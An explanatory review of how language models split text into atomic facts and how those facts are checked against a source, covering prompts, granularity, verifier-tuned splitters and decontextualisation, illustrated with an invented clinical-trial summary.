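# Extracting atomic facts from text with language models and checking them against the source

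## What an atomic fact is and which two checks it needs

Atomic fact extraction breaks a text into short statements that a person or a program can check one at a time. Language models now do most of the splitting, usually on text written by another language model, such as a summary of a report, a biography, or an answer to a question. Such text reads smoothly whether or not it is correct, and a few paragraphs can contain dozens of assertions.

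An *atomic fact* is a short statement that conveys one piece of information and can be judged supported or unsupported. Despite the name, an atomic fact may be false. Other terms in the literature are *claim*, *subclaim* and *proposition*. The *target text* is the text to be split into atomic facts, the *source* is the document that should support it, and the *verifier* is the model or person that compares the two.

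Take an invented source of four sentences:

> A trial led by Ana Ruiz began with 120 patients. Eighteen withdrew, most of them because of cough. Of the 102 who finished, 61 reported fewer attacks. A second trial is planned.

A language model condenses it to one:

> In a trial of 120 patients led by Ana Ruiz, 61 reported fewer attacks and 18 withdrew because of cough.

That sentence splits into five atomic facts:

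1. Ana Ruiz led the trial.
2. The trial had 120 patients.
3. 61 patients reported fewer attacks.
4. 18 patients withdrew.
5. The 18 patients withdrew because of cough.

The source supports the first four but not the fifth, because it gives cough as the reason for most of the 18 withdrawals, not all of them.

### Why a whole summary is a poor unit to judge

No single verdict fits the Ruiz summary well. Calling it "unsupported" equates it with a summary that is entirely invented, while calling it "supported" ignores the error. A middle label such as "partly supported" is of limited help because annotators disagree about when it applies. This mix of supported and unsupported facts is not unusual. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by ChatGPT against Wikipedia. Sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and about 40% of sentences had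 both supported and unsupported facts.

Most summary benchmarks carry one human label per summary, and their official rule is that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators follow this rule. They had five language models judge every sentence separately in four benchmarks, then compared the human label with the lowest sentence score (the strict rule) and with the average (partial credit). On two benchmarks, the human labels tracked the average more closely for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models. The manual review is more persuasive, because the correlations are modest (at best 0.47 for the average against 0.39 for the minimum, on the benchmark with the clearest result) and a judge's stray mistakes distort a minimum more than an average. For this review,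 Zhang, Feng and Zhou took sentences that all five models had marked as unsupported in summaries that people had passed, and re-read them against the source. They agreed with the models in 61 of 78 cases.

The problem persists at the sentence level. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on about 10,000 summary sentences that people had labelled individually, each of which split into roughly five subclaims. The average again beat the minimum, this time in every comparison. Splitting did reveal errors that annotators had missed. One sentence they had passed reported a 40% increase in sales-tax collection; in the source, collection was at 40%, up from 32% at the same point a year earlier. Another cited Resolution 20-0386 where the source has 21-0386. But of 20 passed sentences in which all five models found an unsupported subclaim, the reviewers confirmed only nine, so splitting also produces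 false alarms.

Automatic checkers also miss small errors in long texts. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) gave a small classifier a whole news article and a whole summary, and it caught 52% of the unfaithful summaries. The same classifier caught 96% or more when it received the claims one at a time, but it also raised more false alarms. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, fell from 0.83 to between 0.58 and 0.64. The claim-by-claim version also read the article in smaller pieces, so the higher detection rate can't be credited entirely to splitting the summary into claims.

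### From summary content units to atomic facts

The idea of atomic facts predates the language models that now extract them. In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* proposed the pyramid method as a fairer way to grade summaries. Graders at the time compared each summary with a single human-written one, although people summarising the same documents choose different things to include. With the pyramid method, graders first identify content that recurs across several human summaries. Each recurring piece, no bigger than a clause, is a *summary content unit*, weighted by the number of those summaries that express it.

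Their example comes from four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing. All four report that two Libyans were accused of it, so that unit has weight 4. Three give the year of the indictment, so that unit has weight 3. Those three express the date only as "in 1991", which means little alone. Even in this early work, the annotator therefore had to make the unit readable by itself, by writing a label that states that the two suspects were indicted in 1991.

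A summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach. Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3. The best possible summary with four units has a total weight of 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A summary with one unit of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one that no human summariser included has a total weight of 10, so it scores 10/14, or about 0.71. The unit that no human summariser included adds zero whether it is true or made up, because the pyramid method only measures whether a summary picks the content that people consider important.

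Later work kept the unit and simplified the procedure. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu et al., 2022) introduced Atomic Content Units and used them to collect 22,000 annotations of summaries from 28 systems. The annotator rewrites one human reference summary as atomic statements and marks which of them the machine's summary contains. The score is the number of matched units divided by the number of units in the reference (*PreSumm*, 2025). Researchers then automated the splitting. An earlier tool found units with a semantic role labeller, a program that marks who did what to whom. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) replaces that tool with a language model trained on the human-written units.

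Min and colleagues liken their atomic fact to the summary content unit, which older methods take from human reference summaries to find what a summary left out. Their metric, FActScore, instead splits the machine's text into facts and checks whether a source supports each one, which identifies unsupported claims.

Whoever builds the system has to choose the *granularity*, or how finely to split the text, because "one piece of information" has no fixed size. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits naturally into two claims, but that one could keep splitting and also extract "California exists". They left atomicity out of their criteria for a good claim.

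### Two checks, four outcomes

Each fact that a model extracts needs two checks. The first is for *faithful extraction*, which means that the fact states only what the target text states. The second is for *support*, which means that the source's evidence entails the fact. A text *entails* a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. A fact can pass the first check and fail the second if the target text makes a claim that the source does not support. Both checks compare a short statement with a longer text, often using the same kind of model, which is probably why people confuse them.

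*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) assigns the two jobs to separate components. The decomposer must reproduce the original sentence's claims, whether or not they are true, and only the validator may use the outside source. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements, also requires every sub-claim to follow from the original claim before it is checked against the source.

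The terms for these checks can be misleading. Metropolitansky and Larson list faithfulness, coherence, correctness and entailment as terms that researchers have used for faithful extraction. Their own paper uses "source text" to mean the text that the model splits, whereas in summarisation research a "faithful" summary is one that its source supports. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by asking annotators whether each atomic fact accurately reflects the meaning of its "underlying sentence".

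The checks are independent, so a fact can pass both, fail both, or pass either one alone. In the Ruiz example:

| | The source supports the fact | The source does not support the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **The summary says it** | "18 patients withdrew." The summary earns credit it deserves. | "The 18 patients withdrew because of cough." The check has caught a real error in the summary. |
| **The summary does not say it** | "Most of the 18 patients who withdrew did so because of cough." The extractor has corrected the summary, and the error disappears. | "61 patients were cured." The extractor has made an error, and the summary takes the blame. |

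The silent correction, at the lower left, is the most treacherous of these. With the corrected statement in place of fact 5, all five facts pass and the summary looks perfect, while its readers still see the wrong sentence. A better verifier would not help, because the source really does support the statement that the verifier receives. Only a comparison with the summary reveals the swap. (An extractor that simply leaves fact 5 out does the same damage, and there is then no fact to compare. *Coverage*, the share of the checkable information that the extracted facts capture, needs a measurement of its own.)

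A model can correct a text in this way because it can see the source or because it knows the subject. Zhang and colleagues addressed the first cause by splitting sentences without showing the model the source. Oukelmoun and colleagues tried to prevent the second by instructing the model to copy each claim exactly, even if it looks wrong, and to use no outside knowledge, so that the verifier does not judge a "silently corrected paraphrase". They give this as a reason for the design, not as a measured effect, so it doesn't show how often models make such corrections.

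If the extractor makes the opposite mistake and adds an error, a reviewer at least has a chance of finding it. Zhang and colleagues combined both checks in their manual review of subclaims, counting an error only if the sentence expressed the subclaim and the source contradicted it or failed to support it.

The two questions become one in *direct extraction*, where a model extracts facts from a document itself instead of from a summary of it. The document is then both the target text and the source, so a fact that contains only information from the document is supported by definition.

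Support also differs from truth. If the Ruiz trial's count was wrong and only 58 patients improved, "61 patients reported fewer attacks" is still a supported fact. If Ruiz is a cardiologist but the source never mentions it, "Ana Ruiz is a cardiologist" is true but unsupported. Wanner and colleagues use the example of Sherlock Holmes. A verifier checking against the stories should accept that he lives at 221B Baker Street, although he never existed. Nonfiction sources can contain errors too. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that listed one award for a film in a table but several in the text. They define support relative to a trusted source, which is sensible but leaves the reader to choose that source.

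### From text to score

A full pipeline has six stages, though many systems skip or merge some of them:

1. *Decomposition*: a model splits the target text into atomic facts.
2. *Decontextualisation*: it rewrites each fact so that the fact keeps its meaning when read alone.
3. *Span citation*: each fact receives a pointer to an exact stretch of text.
4. *Extraction check*: someone or something compares the facts with the target text.
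5. *Support check*: the verifier compares each fact with evidence from the source.
6. *Scoring*: a formula turns the verdicts into a number or a label for the whole text.

The extraction check is the easiest stage to leave out. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, describes the measurement as two steps, generating facts and validating them against a knowledge source.

For example, *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) uses a grounding check to evaluate a summariser that reads a scientific paper in chunks and keeps a running summary of at most 500 tokens (words or parts of words). A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, breaks the final summary into standalone claims. The prompt asks for complete sentences with one fact each, explicit nouns in place of pronouns, and no omissions. A model from another company, GPT-4.1, then compares each claim with the parts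 of the paper read so far and labels it entailed, contradicted, or neutral if the paper neither supports nor contradicts it. Fact 5 of the Ruiz summary would be hard to label this way, because it is contradicted if "most" means "not all" and neutral if "most" only means "more than half".

Across 338 papers, GPT-4.1 classified 97.5% of the claims in MaxIM's summaries as entailed and 1.1% as contradicted. The same base model without the special training did slightly better, with 98.0% entailed and 0.5% contradicted. But its summaries contained an average of 33 supported claims, compared with 54 in MaxIM's, so ranking by percentage alone would have put the less informative summaries first. A version trained only to imitate model-written summaries did worse, with 75% entailed and 11.6% contradicted.

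The splitting prompt contains only the summary, so the splitter cannot silently correct a claim by consulting the paper. But the protocol does not compare the extracted claims with the summary, so the percentages describe the claims that Flash-Lite wrote, which may differ from the summary's. Jeong and colleagues repeated the support check with a different verifier, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and found the same pattern. This guards against a biased verifier but would not expose distorted claims, because the second verifier does not see the summary either. Such distortions hardly matter for the drop to 75%, but the summarisers trained by reinforcement learning, including MaxIM, all lie within one percentage point of each other, so a splitter that misstates one claim in a hundred could change their order.

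## How a model is asked to split text into facts

A prompt for splitting text into facts contains the text, an instruction, a format for the answer, and usually a few worked examples. In FActScore, a program cuts a biography into sentences and sends them one at a time to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Before each sentence, the prompt shows eight example sentences, each with the facts it splits into. Seven of the examples are always the same, and a search tool picks the eighth for its similarity to the sentence being split. The model returns a list of facts for each sentence.

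### How much text the model sees

A single sentence is easy to split, but if it begins with "she" or "the trial", the model may have to guess who or what is meant. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, therefore send each sentence with the user's original question and the two sentences on either side. VeriScore, an earlier metric they compare against, includes the three sentences before and the one after.

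*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) cuts long texts into chunks, of about 300 characters in its tests, and breaks at paragraphs, lines or sentences where possible. The model also receives the preceding chunk and, if the text answers a question, that question. Because the model may extract facts from this context too and count them twice, the prompt limits extraction to the current chunk, with one exception. If the chunk is only a name or a place, the model may combine it with the question, since someone who answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has made a claim.

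HallDetect, the checker that Oukelmoun and colleagues built, sends a whole response to the model in one call and caps the number of claims at four per sentence or ten in total, whichever is lower. The cap limits the work of checking, because the verifier compares every claim with up to 31 pieces of the source. But the one-sentence Ruiz summary contains five facts and could yield only four claims. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied had 34.7 facts on average, so a model limited to ten claims would have to leave facts out or combine them. In HallDetect's own worked example, "The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line" remains a single claim, although it states an approval, a cost and a purpose.

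### What the wording guards against

FActScore's one-line instruction is "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts". Wanner and colleagues list two other prompts from the same period. The prompt for WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, asks for "individual facts". The other, by Chen and colleagues, tells the model to split "as much as possible" but add nothing that is not in the sentence, which guards against both coarse splitting and invented facts.

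Later prompts contain more prohibitions. With the Ruiz summary as the text, these are the failures that each wording would prevent:

| Prompt | Wording | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | "independent facts" | "There was a trial", then "It had 120 patients", which makes no sense without the fact before it |
| *OpenFActScore* | "Do not add new entities" | The model names a hospital that it associates with Ruiz |
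| *OpenFActScore* | "do not deviate from the subject" | The model adds a remark about clinical trials in general |
| *OpenFActScore* | "do not repeat facts in the system prompt" | The model copies facts from the worked example into its answer |
| HallDetect | "Do not fix, rephrase, or interpret claims" | "Because of cough" becomes "mostly because of cough" |

The ban on repeating facts follows from a change in prompt layout. FActScore puts the examples and the new sentence into one message. *OpenFActScore* works with chat models and puts its worked example into the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before the user's message. The same prompt also includes the instruction "do not hallucinate" but gives no rule for avoiding hallucination.

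HallDetect requires each claim to be both an exact copy of the source text and a standalone sentence, and these requirements can conflict. For example, turning the phrase "led by Ana Ruiz" into the sentence "Ana Ruiz led the trial" changes the wording. A model can meet both requirements only by copying whole sentences, which may be why the light-rail claim was not split.

TriQua's prompt is several pages long and addresses subtler distortions. The model must keep words such as "may" and "can" so that a possibility does not become a certainty. It must also keep "not" inside the main statement. Otherwise it could extract "the drug cured patients" and record the negation separately, and a verifier might then judge the opposite of what the text says. The model should extract only the facts from a sentence that mixes fact and opinion, such as the release of a product by an "innovative" company.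 One of the ten worked examples pairs a paragraph of pure opinion with an empty list, to show the model that it can return nothing.

The *OpenFActScore* paper does not compare results with and without its prohibitions, so their effect is unknown. It compares four models under the same prompt, scoring each model's facts by their similarity to facts that people had corrected, where 1 is a perfect match. Gemma scored 0.867, Olmo 0.864, Llama 3.1 0.813 and Qwen 0.619. Qwen's score was apparently lower because it wrote out its reasoning along with the facts. The measure matches each generated fact to the closest human-corrected one, so skipping half the facts would lower a model's score only slightly.

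### Sentences, triples and questions

Most splitters return plain sentences, which people can read and any verifier can judge. Some return structured facts instead. *RefChecker* (2024) uses *triples*, a form borrowed from databases of linked facts, in which a relation connects two things: (Ana Ruiz, led, the trial). A triple has no room for a date or a condition. TriQua therefore allows *qualifiers*, which are labelled details attached to a triple. A simple fact is (*s*, *r*, *o*), for subject, relation and object. A complex fact with *m* qualifiers is

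((*s*, *r*, *o*), {(*q*₁, *v*₁), …, (*q*ₘ, *v*ₘ)}),

where each *q* is a label, such as "time", and each *v* is its value, such as "2026".

Liu and colleagues compare the forms on a two-sentence text. The first sentence, "France is located in Europe", gives one fact in every form. The second is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments."

| Form | Facts from the second sentence | Result if only the year is wrong |
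|---|---|---|
| Sentences (VeriScore) | As of 2026, the population of France, excluding overseas departments, was 64.5 million. | The whole fact fails. |
| Triples (*RefChecker*) | (France, has population of, 64.5 million)<br>(France's population of 64.5 million, recorded in, 2026)<br>(France's population of 64.5 million, excludes, overseas departments) | The triple with the year fails. |
| Triple with qualifiers (TriQua) | (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with one qualifier for the year 2026 and one for the exclusion of overseas departments | The verifier marks the year as wrong and leaves the rest standing. |

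The plain triples seem to locate the error just as well, but the first omits the year and the exclusion, so a source that counts the overseas departments would give a higher figure and appear to contradict it. The other two repeat "64.5 million" in their subjects, so if that number is wrong, all three triples are wrong.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, 44% of the facts from ChatGPT biographies and 39% of those from longer GPT-4 answers had at least one qualifier. Two judge models found a misused qualifier in 1.1% to 2.2% of facts, but they agreed only moderately on which ones. In the longer answers, the splitter more often broke the rule that a qualifier may modify only the triple, not another qualifier.

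This structure does not guarantee that a fact is atomic. In one of the prompt's own examples, about attachment theory, the object of a triple is a 21-word clause on how an infant's bond with its caregivers affects emotional development throughout life. The same sentence can also be split in more than one way. "Alberto Malesani managed Italian club Genoa" can become one triple with "Italian club" as a qualifier, or two triples, and Liu and colleagues accept both.

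Triples can also lose content. *RefChecker* extracted 5,198 facts from the 200 longer answers, while TriQua extracted 10,032. *RefChecker* should produce more, because it has to break a qualified statement into several triples. The counts don't show which content was lost, but they fit Liu and colleagues' view that strict triples are poorly suited to abstract text.

Facts can also be written as question-answer pairs. In QASemConsistency, the method in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024), each fact is one link between a *predicate*, usually a verb, and one of its *arguments* (the people, things or circumstances involved). The method phrases each link as a question with its answer. The Ruiz summary would give "Who led the trial? Ana Ruiz" and "Why did 18 patients withdraw? Because of cough." Only the second pair contains the error. Linguists have long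 had formal notations for such links, but annotators need training to use them, whereas anyone can read a question. The paper reports high agreement between the people who used the pairs to mark errors.

### Why "atomic" has no natural stopping point

None of these forms determines how finely a sentence is split. Wanner and colleagues looked at how six methods split a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock, who "passed away on April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California" and left films that "captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers alike". None of the methods separated the month, day and year, or the city and the state, and none produced all four combinations of the two verbs with the two groups of people. Whether they should have depends on the errors one hopes to find. If the source gives 28 April, splitting the date shows that only the day is wrong, but it also adds several more facts to check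 for every date in the text.

Splitting can also go further than is useful. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) split facts that people already considered atomic. "The String is a collection of poetry" became "String exists", "String is a collection" and "The collection is composed of poetry". A grammar-based splitter that Wanner and colleagues tested turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil".

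People also disagree about how large an atomic fact should be. Min and colleagues had experts revise the facts InstructGPT produced. The experts split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so on balance they wanted coarser facts. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote detailed guidelines on pronouns, conditions and conjunctions and revised them several times. They then compared how two people split three German administrative documents and how seven language models split 800. Agreement still varied widely between people, between models, and between people and models. Three documents are a very small sample, but the finding that models disagree rests on a much larger one.

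Schmidt and colleagues trace the problem to two conflicting requirements, that facts be simple and that they be independent of one another. "18 patients withdrew" is simple, but a reader has to know which trial it refers to. "18 of the 120 patients in the trial led by Ana Ruiz withdrew" can be understood alone, but it also states the size of the trial and who led it. Zhang, Fan and colleagues' definition in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) has the same conflict. An atomic claim must be impossible to split without loss of meaning, but it must also carry enough information to be unambiguous without its context. It must also be verifiable and worth checking, which rules out opinions and common knowledge.

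### One property or one relation per fact

Wanner and colleagues took a stopping rule from philosophy. Bertrand Russell held that the simplest facts give a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. *Neo-Davidsonian* semantics, which builds on the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson, treats events as individuals too and rewrites a sentence as a chain of very short statements about them. "18 patients withdrew because of cough" becomes

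∃*e* [withdrawal(*e*) ∧ agent(*e*, the 18 patients) ∧ cause(*e*, cough)].

In words, there was an event *e*, it was a withdrawal, the 18 patients were the ones who withdrew, and cough was the cause. Each statement has one slot if it describes a property and two if it describes a relation. The error in the Ruiz summary is now only in the last statement, which gives the cause.

Wanner and colleagues do not count existence as a property, so "California exists" is not a fact for them. They also let facts overlap and require only that each one be claimed in the sentence. The rule does not settle what counts as one individual, such as whether "April 29, 1980" is a single date or three things.

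Wanner and colleagues taught the rule to a model by example. They took 21 sentences that Min and colleagues had published with their splits, and split them again by hand following the new rule. Their instruction, to decompose the sentence "into individual facts", hardly differed from the older ones.

To compare splitters, they introduced DecompScore, the average number of facts per text that the original sentences support. For a splitter *D* and *N* texts,

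DecompScore(*D*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (number of facts from text *i* that their own sentence supports).

A language model judges each fact using only the sentence it came from. Inventing facts therefore doesn't raise a splitter's score, and omitting or combining them lowers it.

All the splitters worked on the same biographies of 500 people, written by twelve language models from 2023 or earlier. The WiCE prompt scored lowest, with 20.0 supported facts per biography, because its facts were coarse. It almost never added anything the sentence did not say. A prompt that supplied the sentence's grammatical structure scored 27.1, the grammar-based splitter 29.2, and FActScore's prompt and the one by Chen and colleagues both around 32. The Russellian prompt scored highest, at 42.3.

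Worked examples seem to matter more than instructions. The FActScore and Chen prompts differ in wording but use the same examples, and they produced identical splits of a test sentence about the mathematician John Nash. The number of examples mattered little, as DecompScore fell by less than 1% when Wanner and colleagues cut FActScore's fixed examples from seven to one.

Giving a model no examples can sharply lower its score. Zhang, Fan and colleagues asked models to split long Chinese answers into claims and compared these with human-written ones. They used an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's claims that match a human claim word for word with the share of human claims that the model finds. Llama 3 8B scored 0.2% with only a definition of an atomic claim, 20.6% with three worked examples, and 41.1% after training on 350 annotated answers. GPT-3.5 improved much less with the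 examples, from 8.3% to 11.1%. Some of the improvement probably had little to do with splitting. Without examples, one model, Solar, answered partly in English, so the examples may also have shown the models which language to use. Exact matching also rejects correct claims that are worded differently from the human ones.

DecompScore counts repetition as a gain, so a high score is not always a good sign. Wanner and colleagues noticed that FActScore's prompt tends to produce facts that build on each other, for example "Nash earned a degree", "Nash earned a degree in mathematics" and "Nash earned a degree in mathematics in 1948". If Nash had no degree, all three would fail because of one error. Magomere and colleagues later had three annotators grade the splits of 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced them, and the FActScore prompt scored close to zero for avoiding overlap.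 Someone therefore needs to look at the facts as well as the DecompScore. The ideal score for a given text is also unknown.

### Training a splitter to suit its verifier

If no granularity is right in itself, one can choose the one that the verifier handles best. Lu and colleagues define the *atomicity* of a claim as

atomicity = log₂(number of pieces of information).

A claim with one piece has an atomicity of 0, a claim with two pieces has 1, and a claim with four has 2. The term is confusing because a higher atomicity means a less atomic claim. The Ruiz summary has five pieces, so its atomicity is about 2.3.

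To test how the amount of information in a claim affects a verifier's confidence, Lu and colleagues merged human-written facts in pairs, then merged the pairs, up to atomicity 4. They measured confidence as |*P*(true) − *P*(false)|, the gap between the probabilities the verifier gives to the two answers. With retrieved passages, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts. T5, a smaller model trained for fact-checking, was most confident about claims with four pieces of information, also with retrieved passages, so a prompt that always splits text as finely as possible would not suit it.

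*Dynamic decomposition* trains a small network to choose, based on the current list of claims, whether to split the next one. If so, a large language model divides the claim in two and the verifier scores each half. The network's reward is the verifier's average confidence in the halves minus its confidence in the whole. Suppose the verifier gives a claim a 70% chance of being true and a 30% chance of being false. Its confidence is the difference, 0.4. If its confidence in the two halves is 0.8 and 0.6, the average is 0.7 and the reward is +0.3. The process ends when the network selects no more claims to split. Training changes only the small network, not the language model or the verifier.

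Lu and colleagues compared dynamic decomposition with four fixed prompts on claims from two systems, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI. For claims with two or four pieces of information, confidence was 0.07 higher on average with dynamic decomposition. Accuracy was 0.12 higher, but only on the PerplexityAI claims. They describe the accuracy gains on ChatGPT claims as negligible, but several of their results show clearly lower accuracy on those claims. For four-piece claims checked against retrieved passages, accuracy was 65% with dynamic decomposition and between 81% and 89% with the fixed prompts.

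They blame a verifier that was too weak for the harder ChatGPT claims. A simpler explanation is that the verifier may have rejected every claim in some tests. In one setting, without retrieved passages, all four fixed prompts scored exactly 83.5% on four-piece ChatGPT claims, and three of them scored exactly 39.2% on the PerplexityAI ones. Rejecting every claim would produce these scores if 83.5% of the ChatGPT claims and 39.2% of the PerplexityAI claims were unsupported. Dynamic decomposition may then have improved results mainly by making the verifier accept more claims, which helps when most claims are true and hurts when most are false.

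The reward also has a flaw in principle, because it never uses the correct answer. A split that makes the verifier more confident in a wrong verdict earns as much as one that makes it more confident in a right one. Magomere and colleagues correct this in *Distill and Align Decomposition*, which trains the splitter itself. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, works through four steps before it answers:

1. It decides whether the sentence contains anything that one could check.
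2. It rewrites the sentence so that it makes sense alone.
3. It notes relations that the facts must preserve, such as cause, time, negation or who said what.
4. It writes the facts.

The model first imitates about 13,700 splits by a much larger one, Llama 3.1 405B. It then practises on 2,300 claims with known labels and receives a reward with three parts, each between 0 and 1. One part is for correct formatting. Another comes from a judge model with a checklist, which asks, for instance, whether each fact makes a single checkable statement, keeps the necessary qualifiers and adds nothing. The third part depends on the verifier:

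*r* = 1 − (*p̄* − *ℓ*)².

Here *ℓ* is 1 if the original claim is supported and 0 if it is not, and *p̄* is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities for the facts. If a claim splits into two facts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, then *p̄* = √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The reward is 0.84 if the claim is supported and 0.64 if it is not. Greater confidence now raises the reward only when the verifier's verdict is correct.

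Magomere and colleagues tested the splitter in six settings. Four used biographies by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, as single sentences or longer passages, with Wikipedia as the source. The other two used whole answers, from ChatGPT on world knowledge and from Microsoft Copilot on many topics, with Google results as the source. They report the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims:

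| Splitter | Average F1 over six settings | Average facts per input |
|---|---|---|
| Distill and Align, 8B | 71.75% | 8.14 |
| Same prompt, untrained 405B model | 71.07% | 8.71 |
| VeriScore prompt, 8B | 69.76% | 8.33 |
| Same prompt, untrained 8B model | 69.17% | 7.75 |
| Dynamic decomposition | 65.91% | 1.66 |
| FActScore prompt, 8B | 65.51% | 22.92 |

Training made the 8B model perform as well as one fifty times its size, but its whole gain over the untrained version came from the biographies, where F1 rose by 2.0 to 7.5 points. The training claims also came from biographies by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. On the two sets of whole answers, which look less like the training data, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one, scoring 67.2% against 68.6% on world knowledge and 59.2% against 60.0% on Copilot's answers.

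On the Copilot answers, Distill and Align does better than dynamic decomposition on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of supported and unsupported answers that a system gets right. It scores 55.5% against 50.9%, though a coin toss would score 50%. Dynamic decomposition has the highest reported F1 there, 67.6%, but balanced accuracy is a safer comparison because that figure must be an error or a different kind of F1. Dynamic decomposition caught only 8% of the unsupported answers, so an F1 averaged over both classes could not exceed about 56%.

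The checklist keeps the splitter from adapting too closely to one verifier. When Magomere and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and rewarded only formatting and the verifier's verdict, the model learned to write fewer, coarser facts. Its F1 rose from 67.5% to 72.7% on one set of biographies but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on the world-knowledge answers. The fully trained splitter also kept most of its advantage with ClearCheck, a verifier not used in its training, and beat the untrained model in five of the six settings. The exception was again the Copilot answers, which split into about 30 facts each. ClearCheck tends to reject facts too readily, and F1 on these answers dropped to 18.7% with the trained splitter and 24.9% with the untrained one.

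## Making each fact understandable on its own

The fact "18 patients withdrew" does not name its trial, so a verifier could match it with a report on a different trial. Decontextualisation, the rewriting stage of the pipeline, is meant to prevent this.

Pronouns are the most obvious problem, but an extracted fact can also lose a date, a condition or a speaker. The France example below is the familiar one from Liu and colleagues. The others come from Microsoft Research's 2025 blog post *Claimify*, about an extraction system of the same name.

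| What the fact loses | Text (shortened) | Fact | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent | Afghanistan has had challenges similar to those of Libya. | Afghanistan has had challenges similar to those in Libya. | Nobody can tell which challenges "those" are. |
| Date | As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million. | France has a population of 64.5 million. | A figure from another year seems to contradict it. |
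| Condition | The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when members failed to meet their obligations. | The World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers. | There is plenty of evidence that it opposes them, so the fact fails. |
| Speaker | The U.N. found that contaminated water made residents ill. | Contaminated water made residents ill. | One organisation's finding becomes a general assertion. |

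### Two people named Dick Hanley

A fact can contain a full name and still be ambiguous. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) show a biography of Dick Hanley by Llama 2 13B that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has separate pages for two men with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Each fact in the biography is supported by one page or the other, so its FActScore, the percentage of supported facts, is 100%, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the swimmer died in his thirties.

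Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, 4.6 on average. They then had models write a biography for each name from five retrieved passages. One biography of "John Hemming" mixed up three people with that name, attributing the school of one and the physics degree of another to a third, a historian. It still had a FActScore of 100%.

Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. Annotators scored 300 biographies both ways. Under D-FActScore, Llama 2's score fell from 94.8% to 78.4%, Tulu 2's (another open model) from 91.9% to 83.2%, and ChatGPT's from 98.3% to 92.1%. Llama 2 had ranked above Tulu 2 because it copied more from the retrieved passages, but it was worse at distinguishing people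 who share a name. These models date from 2023 and were writing about deliberately ambiguous names, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary biographies by newer models. But checking each fact alone is flawed whichever model wrote the text. An automatic version of D-FActScore that used GPT-3.5 to group the facts found only about half of Llama 2's drop.

D-FActScore restricts the evidence and leaves the facts unchanged, while decontextualisation adds the missing words to the fact. For example, "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970" would correctly fail against both pages.

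### How much context to add

Rewriting facts so that they make sense alone can introduce new errors. Liu and colleagues had two judge models test whether extracted facts were self-contained. On the longer GPT-4 answers, VeriScore did best, with 97% to 98% of its facts passing, compared with 94% to 95% for TriQua and 91% to 92% for RefChecker. But when Liu and colleagues examined the facts themselves, they found that VeriScore sometimes added information that was not in the text.

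When a model adds context to a claim, it can draw on memory instead of the source. Metropolitansky and Larson asked GPT-4o to add all the missing context to a set of claims, and three of the 80 results they reviewed contained outside knowledge. In one, the model wrote out the abbreviation "EVSE", although neither the question nor the context gave the full form. If a guess like this is wrong, a correct statement in the target text can fail the check because of words the model added.

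Adding context can make a fact too specific, even when that context comes from the text. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a claim about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which says that "she" won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because evidence about someone else with the same name could seem to confirm the claim. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" would be enough. If the rewriter also adds her date of birth and her club, the verifier has to confirm those too, and many documents about her will not mention them. Even a full name can cause problems. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) lists reasons why a verdict may be debatable, and one is that the statement gives a person's full name when the document does not.

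Gunjal and Durrett call a fact with the right amount of context a *molecular fact*. It has to meet two criteria:

- *Decontextuality*: read alone, the fact means what the original claim meant in its text.
- *Minimality*: it adds as little as possible to achieve this.

They define minimality by the amount of evidence that would still support the fact. If *M* is the set of rewrites that preserve the meaning, and *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support a rewrite *m*, the best choice is

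*m*\* = argmax |*E*(*m*)|, over all *m* in *M*.

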